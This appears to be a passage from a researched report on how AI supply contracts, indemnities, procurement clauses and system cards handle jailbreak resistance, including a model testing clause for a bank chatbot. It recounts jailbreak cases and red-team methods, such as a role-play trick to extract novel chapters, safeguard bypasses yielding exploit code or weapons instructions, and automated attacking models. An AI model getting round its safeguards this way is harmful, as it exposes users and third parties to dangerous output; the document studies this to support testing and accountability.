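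Anthropic also prohibits using its products to circumvent the guardrails of other platforms, so using its models to attack another supplier's model could breach its terms. Its verification programmes give approved customers adjusted safeguards for cybersecurity and life-science work. These let a biologist ask questions that the filters would normally block, but they don't give permission to attack the filters.

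Customers also have to control their users. Google can suspend a customer that does not correct a violation of Google's acceptable use policy within 24 hours of being asked, even if an end user committed it. OpenAI may ask a customer to close an offending user's account, and may close it itself if the customer is slow to act. It can also suspend the customer's whole service where this is necessary to prevent harm, though it undertakes to try to keep such suspensions narrow. Anthropic can suspend access when any user breaks its usage policy, and accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. One persistent jailbreaker could therefore cause a shop's assistant to be taken offline.

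Suppliers reserve the right to monitor for such attacks. Google may log a customer's prompts when its automated tools detect possible abuse. Anthropic may keep and review inputs and outputs for models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it had agreed with the customer not to retain them. The customer should also keep its own logs, because it might need them to show what a user typed and which filters were on.

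### When an indemnity lapses

All four suppliers offer to defend customers against some claims that a model's output infringes copyright. They differ over whose behaviour can end the protection.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, withhold indemnity when the customer or its end users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filters, safety features or restrictions. They also withhold it when either knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe. A customer can therefore lose its indemnity because of what an end user it doesn't know did on its website.

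Google's wording is better for customers. In the version reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, the indemnity lapses if the *customer* "disregards, disables, or circumvents" filters, instructions or other tools that Google provides. The clause does not mention end users. Google could still argue that a customer who let attacks continue for months had disregarded its tools, but a single jailbreak by a shopper should not void the indemnity.

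Anthropic's indemnity covers outputs generated through "authorized use". Its usage policy bans unauthorised jailbreaking, so the indemnity probably does not cover a jailbroken output. However, the clause describes the customer's use, and a customer could argue that its own use was authorised throughout.

| Supplier | Whose conduct can end the protection | Conduct most relevant to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
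| OpenAI | The customer's or its end users' | Disabling, ignoring or not using safety features; asking for output that is likely to infringe |
| Anthropic | The customer's, and probably its end users' | Use outside the terms, which prohibit unauthorised jailbreaking |
| Google | The customer's | Disregarding, disabling or circumventing filters and other tools |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | The customer's | Failing to put the required mitigations in place or to test the product |

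These indemnities cover only intellectual property claims, so they do not help a customer whose assistant has produced libel or dangerous advice. OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude trademark claims over the use of output in trade, and TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* describes a similar exclusion at Microsoft.

### Microsoft's copyright commitment

In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend customers sued over its Copilot products and pay any judgment or settlement, provided they had used the built-in guardrails and filters. Microsoft said it set these conditions because people could misuse the technology (quoted in InfoQ, 2023). Microsoft later extended the promise to the Azure OpenAI Service, where customers build their own products and can change many of the settings.

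Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out what those customers must do. Most of the requirements have applied since 1 December 2023. Every product must have a system prompt that instructs the model not to infringe copyright. The customer must also evaluate the product with tests "designed to detect the output of third-party content", using guided red-teaming, systematic measurement or an equivalent method. If the tests reveal "significant ongoing reproduction", the customer must address it. The customer must keep a report of the results and mitigations, and give it to Microsoft if somebody makes a claim.

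Products for open-ended writing must also have two filters set to block, one for known protected text and one, called Prompt Shield, for jailbreaks. Products that generate code need the jailbreak filter too, but their filter for protected code may label a match instead of blocking it if the customer complies with the cited licence. If a customer uses a faster setting that shows output before the filter has finished checking it, the commitment does not cover text that the filter later flags. It still covers flagged code if the customer complies with the cited licence.

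Microsoft requires no additional filters for image generation, speech recognition or other uses. Its Copilots with fixed safety systems are exempt from all of these requirements, including the testing, because the customer can't change the safeguards.

Suppose a publisher of study guides builds a writing assistant on Azure. Its staff make 500 requests for passages from novels and textbooks, and 12 answers reproduce protected text. They improve the system prompt and repeat the test, and this time one answer does. The report should contain both results and explain the change. Microsoft does not define "significant", so it is unclear whether one answer in 500 still needs attention. Microsoft also does not specify a number of prompts, a grading method or a date for the next test.

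The publisher's test could consist of 500 plain requests and no jailbreaks, and Microsoft states that customers have no duty to test Microsoft's own services directly. The customer must keep the jailbreak filter on but does not have to show how often it works. Microsoft's commitment therefore depends on a documented test for copying and a particular configuration, neither of which is evidence that the product resists jailbreaks.

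The definition of a use case leaves another gap because it depends on a product's "major intended use". A shop's assistant is meant to answer questions about sizes and deliveries, which is arguably not open-ended writing. The shop may therefore not have to switch on the jailbreak filter to keep its protection, even though a jailbreak could make the assistant produce open-ended writing. The shop would still be foolish to leave the filter off on the strength of this argument.

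A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it has to demonstrate that it met all the relevant requirements. The test report is the only record that Microsoft expressly tells customers to keep, but a report from March does not show which filters were on in October. A customer should also record its settings and system prompt each time they change, and keep all these records for as long as somebody could sue over the output.

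Microsoft gives customers six months to adopt new requirements for existing services, though requirements for new models and features can apply from their launch. This notice period is longer than the other suppliers', but it covers changes to the customer's duties and does not oblige Microsoft to announce that the jailbreak filter has become easier to evade.

### A retailer's assistant

Suppose a clothing retailer pays $60,000 a year to build a shopping assistant on an OpenAI model under the May 2025 agreement, and that the agreement's indemnity has the exclusions in OpenAI's current service terms. A user gets the assistant to recite several chapters of a recent novel by telling it that the two of them are rehearsing a play. The user then posts the chapters online with the retailer's logo visible. The novel's publisher sues the retailer and wins $400,000, and the retailer spends another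 $150,000 on lawyers.

The retailer asks OpenAI to pay. OpenAI could refuse by arguing that the user should have known the output was likely to infringe, which is hard to dispute when the user asks for chapters of a novel. It could also argue that the user "ignored" a safety restriction. The retailer might reply that it had switched on every filter, and that the user had defeated the restrictions rather than ignored them. That is a reasonable argument against the second exclusion, but it doesn't affect the first. OpenAI could also point out that the exclusions cover output used in combination with other companies' products, and the assistant is the retailer's product.

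The retailer could instead try to claim for breach of the warranty, but it would have to find something in the documentation that the service failed to match. Even then, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully, the agreement limits its liability to the $60,000 the retailer paid in the previous year. The retailer would bear at least $490,000 of its $550,000 loss. It could not normally recover profits lost because embarrassed customers stayed away.

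The publisher might sue OpenAI as well. The retailer has promised to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the retailer's applications, and the annual limit does not apply to indemnities. So the retailer could have to pay OpenAI's damages on top of its own. OpenAI might also accuse the retailer of permitting the user to bypass its safeguards. This accusation would be weak if the retailer's terms of use banned jailbreaking and it closed offending accounts, but stronger if it had watched the same user try for weeks.

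The indemnity mainly protects the retailer against accidental infringement, where the user did nothing wrong. If an ordinary shopper asks for a description of a coat and the model copies one from a competitor's catalogue, none of the exclusions need apply, except perhaps the one for combinations with other products. If none applies, OpenAI would have to defend the retailer and pay the damages, without a limit.

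Suppose the user gets the assistant to recommend a dangerous mixture of cleaning products and posts the answer, and a teenager who follows it is injured. If the family sues the retailer, OpenAI's indemnity does not apply, because the claim does not concern intellectual property. If the family sues OpenAI, the retailer's indemnity to OpenAI probably applies. The contract cannot stop the family from suing either company, and whether they would win depends on law outside the contract. The retailer could try to recover its losses from the user, who may be anonymous or have no money.

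With Anthropic, the retailer would be in a similar position. It would have to defend Anthropic against claims related to its users' violations of the usage policy, which lists jailbreaking as a violation. With Google, the retailer would be more likely to keep its copyright indemnity, because the exclusion covers only the customer's own conduct. With Azure OpenAI, much would depend on whether the retailer had kept its test report and could prove its settings, although Microsoft's Product Terms contain further conditions.

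A dispute between the retailer and either OpenAI or Anthropic would normally go to arbitration. An arbitrator's decision that a jailbreaker had "ignored" a restriction would not bind a court in a later case, so customers may wait a long time for an authoritative interpretation of these clauses.

### Why suppliers refuse to promise resistance

Experts find universal jailbreaks so often that a supplier that guaranteed complete resistance would probably break its promise within days. A supplier could make a limited promise, for instance that experts would need at least 40 hours to find such a jailbreak, but it would still face an unusual financial risk because a universal jailbreak works on many customers' products at once. If 10,000 customers each paid $60,000 a year and each had a valid claim up to the usual limit of one year's fees, the supplier would owe $600 million for one flaw.

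Suppliers can also argue that they don't control the finished product. The retailer writes the system prompt, chooses some of the filter settings, and decides whether the assistant can see shoppers' orders. It can also limit how much each user types and watch for odd conversations. A supplier that paid for the losses from every jailbreak would have to charge its careful clients more to cover the careless ones.

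Customers can reply that they control even less. They can't retrain the model to refuse, they can't see most of the supplier's test results, and they may need permission to run their own attacks. The supplier knows far more about the model's weaknesses and is in the best position to fix them. An indemnity that ends when a user gets around a safeguard is also odd, since safeguards exist largely to deal with users who misbehave.

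Suppliers have the better argument about whether they should guarantee that a model resists jailbreaking, at least while nobody can build one that resists every attack. They have a much weaker case for not promising to test each new version, tell customers about the results, or warn them before loosening a filter, because they control all of these. A supplier could make any of these promises without becoming liable for every successful jailbreak, but customers who want them currently have to negotiate for them.

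## What can a customer require in a contract?

A customer can require any test of jailbreak resistance that the supplier will agree to. Governments are large enough to write their own terms, and several have published them. These terms entitle buyers to test records, audits or notice of weaker safeguards, which suppliers' standard contracts mostly don't offer. But the buyer usually still has to work out how much resistance it needs and how to measure it.

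### Public buyers

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are an optional working document that a public body can attach to a contract. The clauses require the supplier to give the system an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity". An annex on how to achieve this mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but not jailbreaks. The annex also uses the phrase "unauthorised third parties" from Article 15 of the AI Act, so it is unclear, as it is in the Act, whether a system's own users count as attackers.

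Another provision covers jailbreaks better, because it requires the supplier to test before delivery whether its precautions work under "Reasonably Foreseeable Misuse". This includes use outside the system's purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. A job applicant who tries to talk a screening chatbot into recommending him would fit this definition. The supplier must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the clauses don't supply any. The remaining risk only has to be acceptable in the supplier's own judgement.

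The clauses are stronger on records and audits. The supplier must hand over its test logs and signed, dated test reports, and keep the system's automatic logs for the length of the contract. The public body may audit the supplier once a year or after a substantial modification. It pays for the auditor and may publish the conclusions. If the audit finds a defect, the supplier has a reasonable time to fix it before being in default.

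In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells complains that the 2025 revision only added a cross-reference to the AI Act to the article on robustness. An earlier post, *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, similarly criticizes the clauses on human oversight, whose annex left the measures undefined. The criticism is fair, because a town council that buys one AI system is poorly placed to set its own threshold for jailbreak resistance. According to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the light version of the clauses, for systems that are not high-risk, keeps the requirement of appropriate robustness but drops the quality management system and the assessment of conformity before delivery.

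In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use. Its clause on large language models took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, AI agents and similar products that handle government data, and overrides any conflicting terms of service.

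Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run automated assessments of a model's safety and suspend its use at any time. A supplier could therefore hardly use its standard ban on bypassing safeguards to stop the government from testing them. The supplier must also report, within seven days, any change that materially weakens its safety guardrails. Will does not mention jailbreaks. Loosening a filter could clearly count as such a change, but the discovery of a new jailbreak probably would not, because the product would not have changed.

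*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy another part of the clause, which gives the buyer notice of a new model, access to it, and a chance to run its own tests. An agency could then attack the new model before relying on it.

Public buyers don't always want models to refuse more requests. GSA's March 2026 draft clause would have barred models from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's own policies, but GSA dropped this rule in its June revision (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Under the rule, a working safeguard could have breached the contract. A buyer and a supplier therefore need to agree on what the model should refuse before they can agree on how reliably it should do so.

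In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies that buy language models to obtain the supplier's acceptable use policy and its model, system or data cards. These documents contain only the jailbreak results that the supplier has chosen to include.

Australia published model clauses for government purchases of AI in March 2025, according to AGS's *Legal update no. 327* (2025). The Digital Transformation Agency also has a complete contract, the *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*. For off-the-shelf products, the template requires the seller to test in line with "the AI Technical Standard and best industry practice", and it lets the buyer test too. That standard is the agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025). The template's testing clauses for these products do not mention jailbreaks, but the seller's tests must identify any output that may harm a person.

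The template also requires the seller to ensure that the system "does not cause harm to any person". No chatbot developer could keep that promise if it were taken literally, and a court might well read it more narrowly. Under more practical provisions, the seller must report incidents and hazards immediately, the buyer must be able to stop the system at once, and the system must keep logs that make both foreseeable use and misuse traceable.

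A seller needs the buyer's approval before changing the underlying model in a way that would stop it from meeting the agreed requirements. The template lists the model's country of origin, its ownership and the location of data as examples of such requirements. If the buyer also wants to approve changes that make the model easier to jailbreak, it has to add a level of jailbreak resistance to the specification.

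### Private buyers

Commercial contracts are mostly confidential, so it is hard to know how often private buyers obtain such terms. The Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement* encourages company lawyers to use the EU clauses, which it describes as "rapidly becoming" a reliable source of good practice, but this recommendation does not show how many signed contracts include them.

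Large companies commonly send a supplier a security questionnaire before signing a contract. If the question is "Do you test for jailbreaks?", a supplier that typed in ten prompts last year can truthfully answer yes. The buyer learns more by asking for the date of the last test, the version and filters tested, the number of attempts and the number of successes. The buyer should attach the answers to the contract, because many contracts exclude reliance on anything the supplier said beforehand.

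A right to audit may also give the buyer less than they expect. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes assessments that confirm whether a developer did its own tests properly from those that apply independent methods. An auditor entitled to do only the first kind could review the supplier's jailbreak tests, and perhaps repeat them, but not try different attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* direct auditors to review existing SOC 2 and ISO 42001 reports, neither of which measures a model's resistance to jailbreaking.

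Financial companies in the EU have some of these rights by law under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. When an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give a bank rights of access, inspection and audit. It must also oblige the supplier to cooperate if the bank has to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which professionals imitate real attacks on live systems. DORA does not mention jailbreaks, but a bank could use such a test on a chatbot that assesses loans. A chatbot that only gives opening hours is unlikely to support a critical or important function.

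*Response to Consultation*, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), suggests what an insurer might want to know about such a system. AIUC certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them, and it was commenting on draft guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body for financial regulation. For high-risk uses, AIUC wants a financial company to record the test methods, conditions, acceptance criteria, limitations and results, along with the company's audit rights and the supplier's duty to report changes. AIUC would profit from more assessments, but it rightly argues that testing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether the finished product is under control.

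AIUC's certification scheme, AIUC-1, covers jailbreaks. LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI evaluation, reproduces a control under which "qualified third parties" must conduct adversarial testing. The Cloud Security Alliance lists safeguards against jailbreak attempts among the things the scheme assesses, and *What is AIUC-1*, from the AI voice company ElevenLabs, gives a similar description. These industry descriptions establish that certification involves outside testing, but they don't show how many attacks a certified product withstood. A buyer should therefore ask for the test report as well as the certificate.

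Other schemes require less. HITRUST, which certifies information security, has drafted a requirement that a company evaluate at least twice a year whether its models need more protection against evasion and poisoning. The company must document each evaluation and carry out any measures it finds necessary. It could apparently decide that none are necessary without testing the model by attacking it.

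### A promise that is too vague to enforce

Suppose the Irish bank from the earlier example buys its customer-service chatbot ready-made from a software company. The contract requires the company to "maintain industry-standard protection against jailbreaking." A customer then persuades the chatbot to confirm a mortgage at 0.1% and posts the conversation online. The bank accuses the software company of breach of contract.

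The bank has to prove that the chatbot's protection was below the industry standard, but no accepted standard specifies a level of protection. The software company can point out that experts have found jailbreaks for even the best-defended models, so one successful jailbreak doesn't show that its protection was unusually weak. It can also argue that the customer merely confused the chatbot about interest rates and did not jailbreak it. Each side can find an expert to support it. The bank could probably prove a breach only if the chatbot had almost no protection.

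### The same promise with numbers

The bank could ask for this clause instead:

1. "Prohibited Output" means a message in which the chatbot offers or confirms an interest rate that is not in the Bank's rate table at that time.
2. An independent tester, whom the parties choose jointly, shall attack the chatbot in the form that customers use, with all filters on. The tester may use ordinary customer accounts, any published jailbreak method, 40 hours of skilled work and €5,000 of computing.
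3. The tester shall make 1,000 attempts. Each attempt is a new conversation in which the tester sends up to ten messages and may adapt them to the chatbot's answers. No method may account for more than 20 attempts.
4. The tester shall not show its attacks to the Supplier before a test, and shall write new ones for each later test.
5. The Supplier passes if no more than four attempts produce a Prohibited Output, so that the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is below 1%. The chatbot must also correctly answer at least 285 of 300 ordinary questions about rates.
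6. The tester shall test the chatbot before launch and every six months. It shall also test any change to the model, system prompt, filters or account access before the change reaches customers. For urgent security fixes, and for jailbreaks that the Bank reports and the tester can repeat, it shall test within ten business days.
7. The report shall state the model version, the configuration, the dates, the effort spent, how the tester judged the answers, and the number of attempts and successes for each type of attack. The tester shall keep the full transcripts for three years.
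8. If the chatbot fails, the Supplier shall correct it and pay for a new test within 15 business days. Until it passes, the Bank may suspend the chatbot and stop paying. After a second failure in a row, the Bank may end the contract and recover any fees it has paid in advance.

If the tester now reports seven successes, the software company has failed, and the bank doesn't need an expert to prove it. The company can still dispute whether a particular message confirmed a rate, but that is a much narrower dispute than one about an industry-wide standard.

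This is possible because the clause defines prohibited output narrowly. The tester can find the rates in each answer and compare them with a table. If the clause prohibited "harmful financial advice" instead, the tester would probably need an automated grader, whose mistakes could determine the result. MLCommons reports that the grader for its jailbreak benchmark has a false-unsafe rate of 29.7% and a false-safe rate of 17.1%. At that false-unsafe rate, a chatbot that never failed would appear to fail about 297 times in 1,000 attempts.

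The definition also makes the promise easier to keep. The software company can add an ordinary program that checks every rate against the table before the customer sees the answer. The program works even if the user has jailbroken the model, though a user might get round it by asking the model to write the rate in words or in code. A supplier that can't promise its model will resist jailbreaks in general may still be able to promise that one specific output will be rare.

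The attacker's budget should depend on what an attacker could gain. Few people would spend more than €5,000 to get a screenshot of an absurd mortgage offer. If the chatbot could move money between accounts, the budget would have to be much higher. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures the cost of finding a jailbreak. A contract could also use this measure and require, for example, that a repeatable jailbreak cost at least €20,000 to find.

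The software company will look closely at the pass mark, because a product that meets the 1% target can still fail the test. If the attempts are independent, its chances are as follows.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance of passing (four or fewer successes in 1,000) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Over 99% |
| 0.2% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 44% |
| 1% | 3% |

A chatbot with a true rate of 0.5%, half the target, would still fail the test more than half the time. To pass reliably, the company needs a rate of about 0.2%. It might fairly ask for a larger test, which would better distinguish a good product from a bad one, or for a free second attempt after a narrow failure. The bank should be wary of the second attempt, since it would give a chatbot just over the limit two chances to pass by luck.

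The attempts won't be fully independent, because 20 of them may use the same method, so the confidence bound is less reliable than it looks. The customer can still easily prove a breach, because both sides agreed beforehand that five successful attempts would count as a failure.

The 300 ordinary questions are there because the company could otherwise pass by making the chatbot refuse to discuss interest rates.

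### Would the clause work in practice?

The most serious difficulty is that the software company may not know when its product has changed. It builds on a developer's model, and developers' standard terms contain no specific promise to announce weaker safeguards. The company can choose a fixed version of the model if the developer offers one, but the developer may still change the filters around it. GSA's clause requires notice within seven days, but a bank with less influence than GSA would have to check for changes itself.

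The bank could do this cheaply by running 50 of the tester's old attacks every week. If an unannounced update raised their success rate to 10%, the bank would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one success. If the rate rose only to 2%, the chance would be 64%. One success in this small test would not prove a breach, but the bank could report it and get a full test if the tester could repeat it. Under developers' usual terms, the software company would need written permission for all these attacks.

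If the company must run 1,000 test conversations before every small adjustment to a filter, it will put off improvements. AIUC recommends targeted reassessment, in which the company repeats only the tests that a change could affect. Its list of changes that should lead to a reassessment is longer than the one in the clause and includes new tools, new groups of customers and newly discovered threats. The bank could accept a test of 200 attempts for minor changes, provided the contract defines "minor" rather than leaving that to the company.

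The attacks also stay secret only until the test begins, when the tester has to type them into the chatbot and the software company's logs record all 1,000. The company could then train its filters on them and do very well on the next test without making the chatbot much safer, so the clause requires new attacks for each test. The company might also recognise the tester's accounts and apply stricter filters to them, so the tester should use accounts that look like those of ordinary customers and spread its attempts over several weeks.

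The company needs to see the successful attacks after testing so that it can fix the weaknesses. The tester should hand them over and from then on count them only when checking that the fixes worked.

A full report could help criminals if it leaked, so under the clause the bank gets the numbers and the types of attack, while the transcripts stay with the tester. But a jailbreak of the underlying model may work on hundreds of other companies' products, and a strict confidentiality clause could prevent the tester from warning the developer. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* objects to overly broad confidentiality agreements and points out that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak. It proposes an independent clearing house to assess reports and alert everyone affected. Until one exists, the contract should at least allow the tester to inform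 the developer immediately.

A chatbot that passes the test will still sometimes be jailbroken. At a true rate of 0.2%, a customer who keeps trying will eventually get the mortgage offer. The clause doesn't compensate the bank for the embarrassment. The bank could ask for compensation too, but the software company would charge more or refuse, since its own supplier is unlikely to share the cost.

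Small customers may not get any of this. Even GSA made concessions after more than 75 comments on its summer draft, and Will reports that the final clause caps a contractor's liability for the cost of decommissioning a system at 25% of the affected order. A dentist who pays €2,000 a year for a booking assistant can't expect the supplier to negotiate, and buying a full test would make no sense if it cost €15,000.

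Several customers could share the cost of a test. AIUC notes that the Financial Stability Board's draft discusses pooled audits, in which institutions commission one audit together. Forty dentists who use the same assistant could pay €375 each for a €15,000 test, provided their settings are nearly identical. If they can't organise this, they could ask the supplier for its latest test report, a warning before it weakens a safeguard, and a refund if they leave because of the change. These terms cost the supplier little, so it has less reason to refuse them.

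## What have developers documented, and who has checked it?

A small customer who asks for a supplier's latest jailbreak test will probably get a link to the developer's system card. The better cards now give testing hours, numbers of prompts and examples of what went wrong. Customers still can't use them to compare two developers' models, because each developer tests different configurations against different attackers. The outsiders who check the results are often firms that the developer chose.

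### What the documents contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes jailbreak tests by its own staff and by three outside firms. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives outside findings on the model's biology safeguards. xAI (2025) tested an earlier model, Grok 4 Fast, on a public benchmark of malicious tasks for AI agents.

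| Model | Test | Configuration | Attacker | Result or measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Reproducing exploits for known software flaws | Cyber safeguards on | Trajectory Labs, about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak; four exploits, each with a second model's help |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Cyber safeguards on | Gray Swan's automated attacker | Useful answers to two |
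| Claude Fable 5.1 | Child-safety conversations | Production filters off | Another Claude model playing the user | 84% handled appropriately, or 100% with the instructions used on claude.ai |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber jailbreaks | Production safeguards off | OpenAI's own set of evaluations | 91.5% refused |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests about evading biosecurity screening | Filters off, and filters on | SecureBio, about three weeks for all its tests | An early version rarely refused with filters off; production versions always refused |
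| Grok 4 Fast | Malicious agent tasks | Model working as an agent | Public benchmark, with and without jailbreaks | Share of tasks completed |

A customer can't use this table to rank the developers, because Anthropic's outside testers had to get past the filters as well as the model's refusals, while OpenAI's 91.5% measures only refusals.

Configuration matters just as much within one document. Anthropic put plain harmful requests to Fable 5.1 in seven languages, across 16 areas of its usage policy, with production filters off. The model responded harmlessly to 99.53% of them with the standing instructions used on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, and to 94.67% without them. The failure rate was about eleven times as high without the instructions. A company that builds on the model without those instructions, and whose own instructions cover only its products, should expect a rate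 nearer the lower figure, although Anthropic's filters may block some of the additional harmful responses. Anthropic also warns that it grades this test strictly, and that many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use and loss of control, and separately assesses dangerous abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Companies can run the model as a single agent or as several working together. A jailbreak result for one mode might not hold for the other, so a customer should ask which one xAI tested.

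Google DeepMind refers readers to its safety reports for full results and to its model cards for summaries. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that pursue goals of their own. Android Authority, citing a Korean newspaper, reported that soon after the model's release, the South Korean start-up Aim Intelligence said it had bypassed the safeguards in five minutes and obtained instructions for biological and chemical weapons. The account doesn't establish whether the instructions would have worked, and Aim Intelligence benefits from such headlines because its business is testing AI systems.

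Developers used to be freer to publish nothing. In 2025, Fortune reported that experts had criticised the short model cards that Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta published for Llama 4. OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, so it released no safety report for it. California now requires large developers to publish a summary with each new frontier model, but a developer can still dispute whether a model counts as frontier. China's public list shows only which services have passed.

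### Claude Fable, from launch to retest

Anthropic has published enough about its Fable models for readers to follow one test programme from the first release, through a failure, to the next round of tests. It released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that pass some queries to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Vetted organisations could use the same model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

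Within three days, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government responded with export controls, which it lifted on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers very little. Anthropic had given the same problems to other models, and at least eight of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the code in the Amazon report gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have got Fable 5 to do.

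Anthropic then trained a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it blocks the technique that led to the export controls "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of resistance to new ones. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't report how long they spent or how many attacks they tried, so outsiders can give their endorsement only limited weight.

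A second dispute that month was over what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what the hacker presented as its hidden instructions. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Leaked instructions don't meet that test, and Anthropic publishes its own anyway. But readers can't tell from screenshots whether an answer about chemistry gives meaningful help, and neither side published enough to settle the question.

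In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filters because they had blocked too many ordinary health questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The name "Fable 5" had covered at least three sets of filters in two months, so a customer who read the June documents in August was reading about outdated safeguards. OpenAI keeps a change log with its GPT-6.2 card, which would be a sensible place to record such changes.

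For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran an automated internal test in which a language model without safeguards acts as a human red-teamer. This attacking model can call the protected model up to 400 times on each task, is told when a filter has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. The tasks include ransomware, data theft and attacks on real software flaws, all inside isolated test environments. A program checks whether the attacking model has reached its goal, so the results depend little on graders' opinions. Anthropic had replaced some tasks since its previous report, so it ran the new set eight times on each of four models, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

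The outside firms tested for longer. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks after its 74 hours, and Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. One consisted of finding and patching a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, Fable 5.1 supplied only material that the policy also permits, and it had no information about the target or the overall aim. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

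Anthropic doesn't treat these four as failures of its safeguards, but an attacker wouldn't care which model did which part of the work. Anthropic's best reply is that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. It could have tested this by giving the four tasks to the second model alone, much as it did when checking the Amazon report in June. Until someone runs that test, a cautious regulator could reasonably record all four as partial successes.

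Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. If the harmful questions are a fair sample, this attacker's true success rate on such questions could still be as high as about 3%.

The rules on what to block had also changed between the two models. Fable 5's filters blocked some requests to find vulnerabilities, and the Amazon researchers' main achievement was getting round that block. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, with good reason, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. But a model can have fewer jailbreaks than its predecessor partly because its developer now allows more, so a comparison between versions should apply one policy to both.

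Anthropic's main conclusion is that it found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". Its draft severity scale scores a jailbreak on how much it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that takes specialists months to find scores zero for discoverability. A universal jailbreak that hard to find might therefore rate below critical, unless Anthropic used its discretion to raise the rating. For Fable 5.1, the statement that Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak is more informative than Anthropic's main conclusion.

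The card is a fairly good record. It gives the model version, the safeguards in place and the number of requests, and in it Anthropic acknowledges that jailbreaking is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". It doesn't give the testers' fees or the hours that 10a Labs and Gray Swan spent, and readers can't see the transcripts Anthropic used to judge the 11 candidates. The card was also soon out of date, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, ten weeks later.

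### Studies of the documents

Researchers have compared such documents with the rules, mostly by reading them. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages matching each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, at least five companies had relevant passages.

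This finding answers the complaint that the Code includes measures nobody follows, but it is much weaker evidence that companies comply. If five of the thirteen companies had a relevant passage on a measure, the other eight would have none, and even a relevant passage may promise less than the measure requires. Stelling and colleagues state that their mapping does not indicate legal compliance. The mapping also predates the final Code, so a company's lawyers couldn't rely on it to show that an old safety framework meets the current text.

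The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers more directly. For each kind of risk, it records whether the developer reported tests, in how much detail, and whether outsiders ran their own tests. Some developers had entries of "None" where another had 30 pages. The 30-page document assessed a model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives people. Susceptibility to jailbreaks was one subject among many, so a high mark for the document's detail doesn't necessarily mean that the jailbreak testing was detailed.

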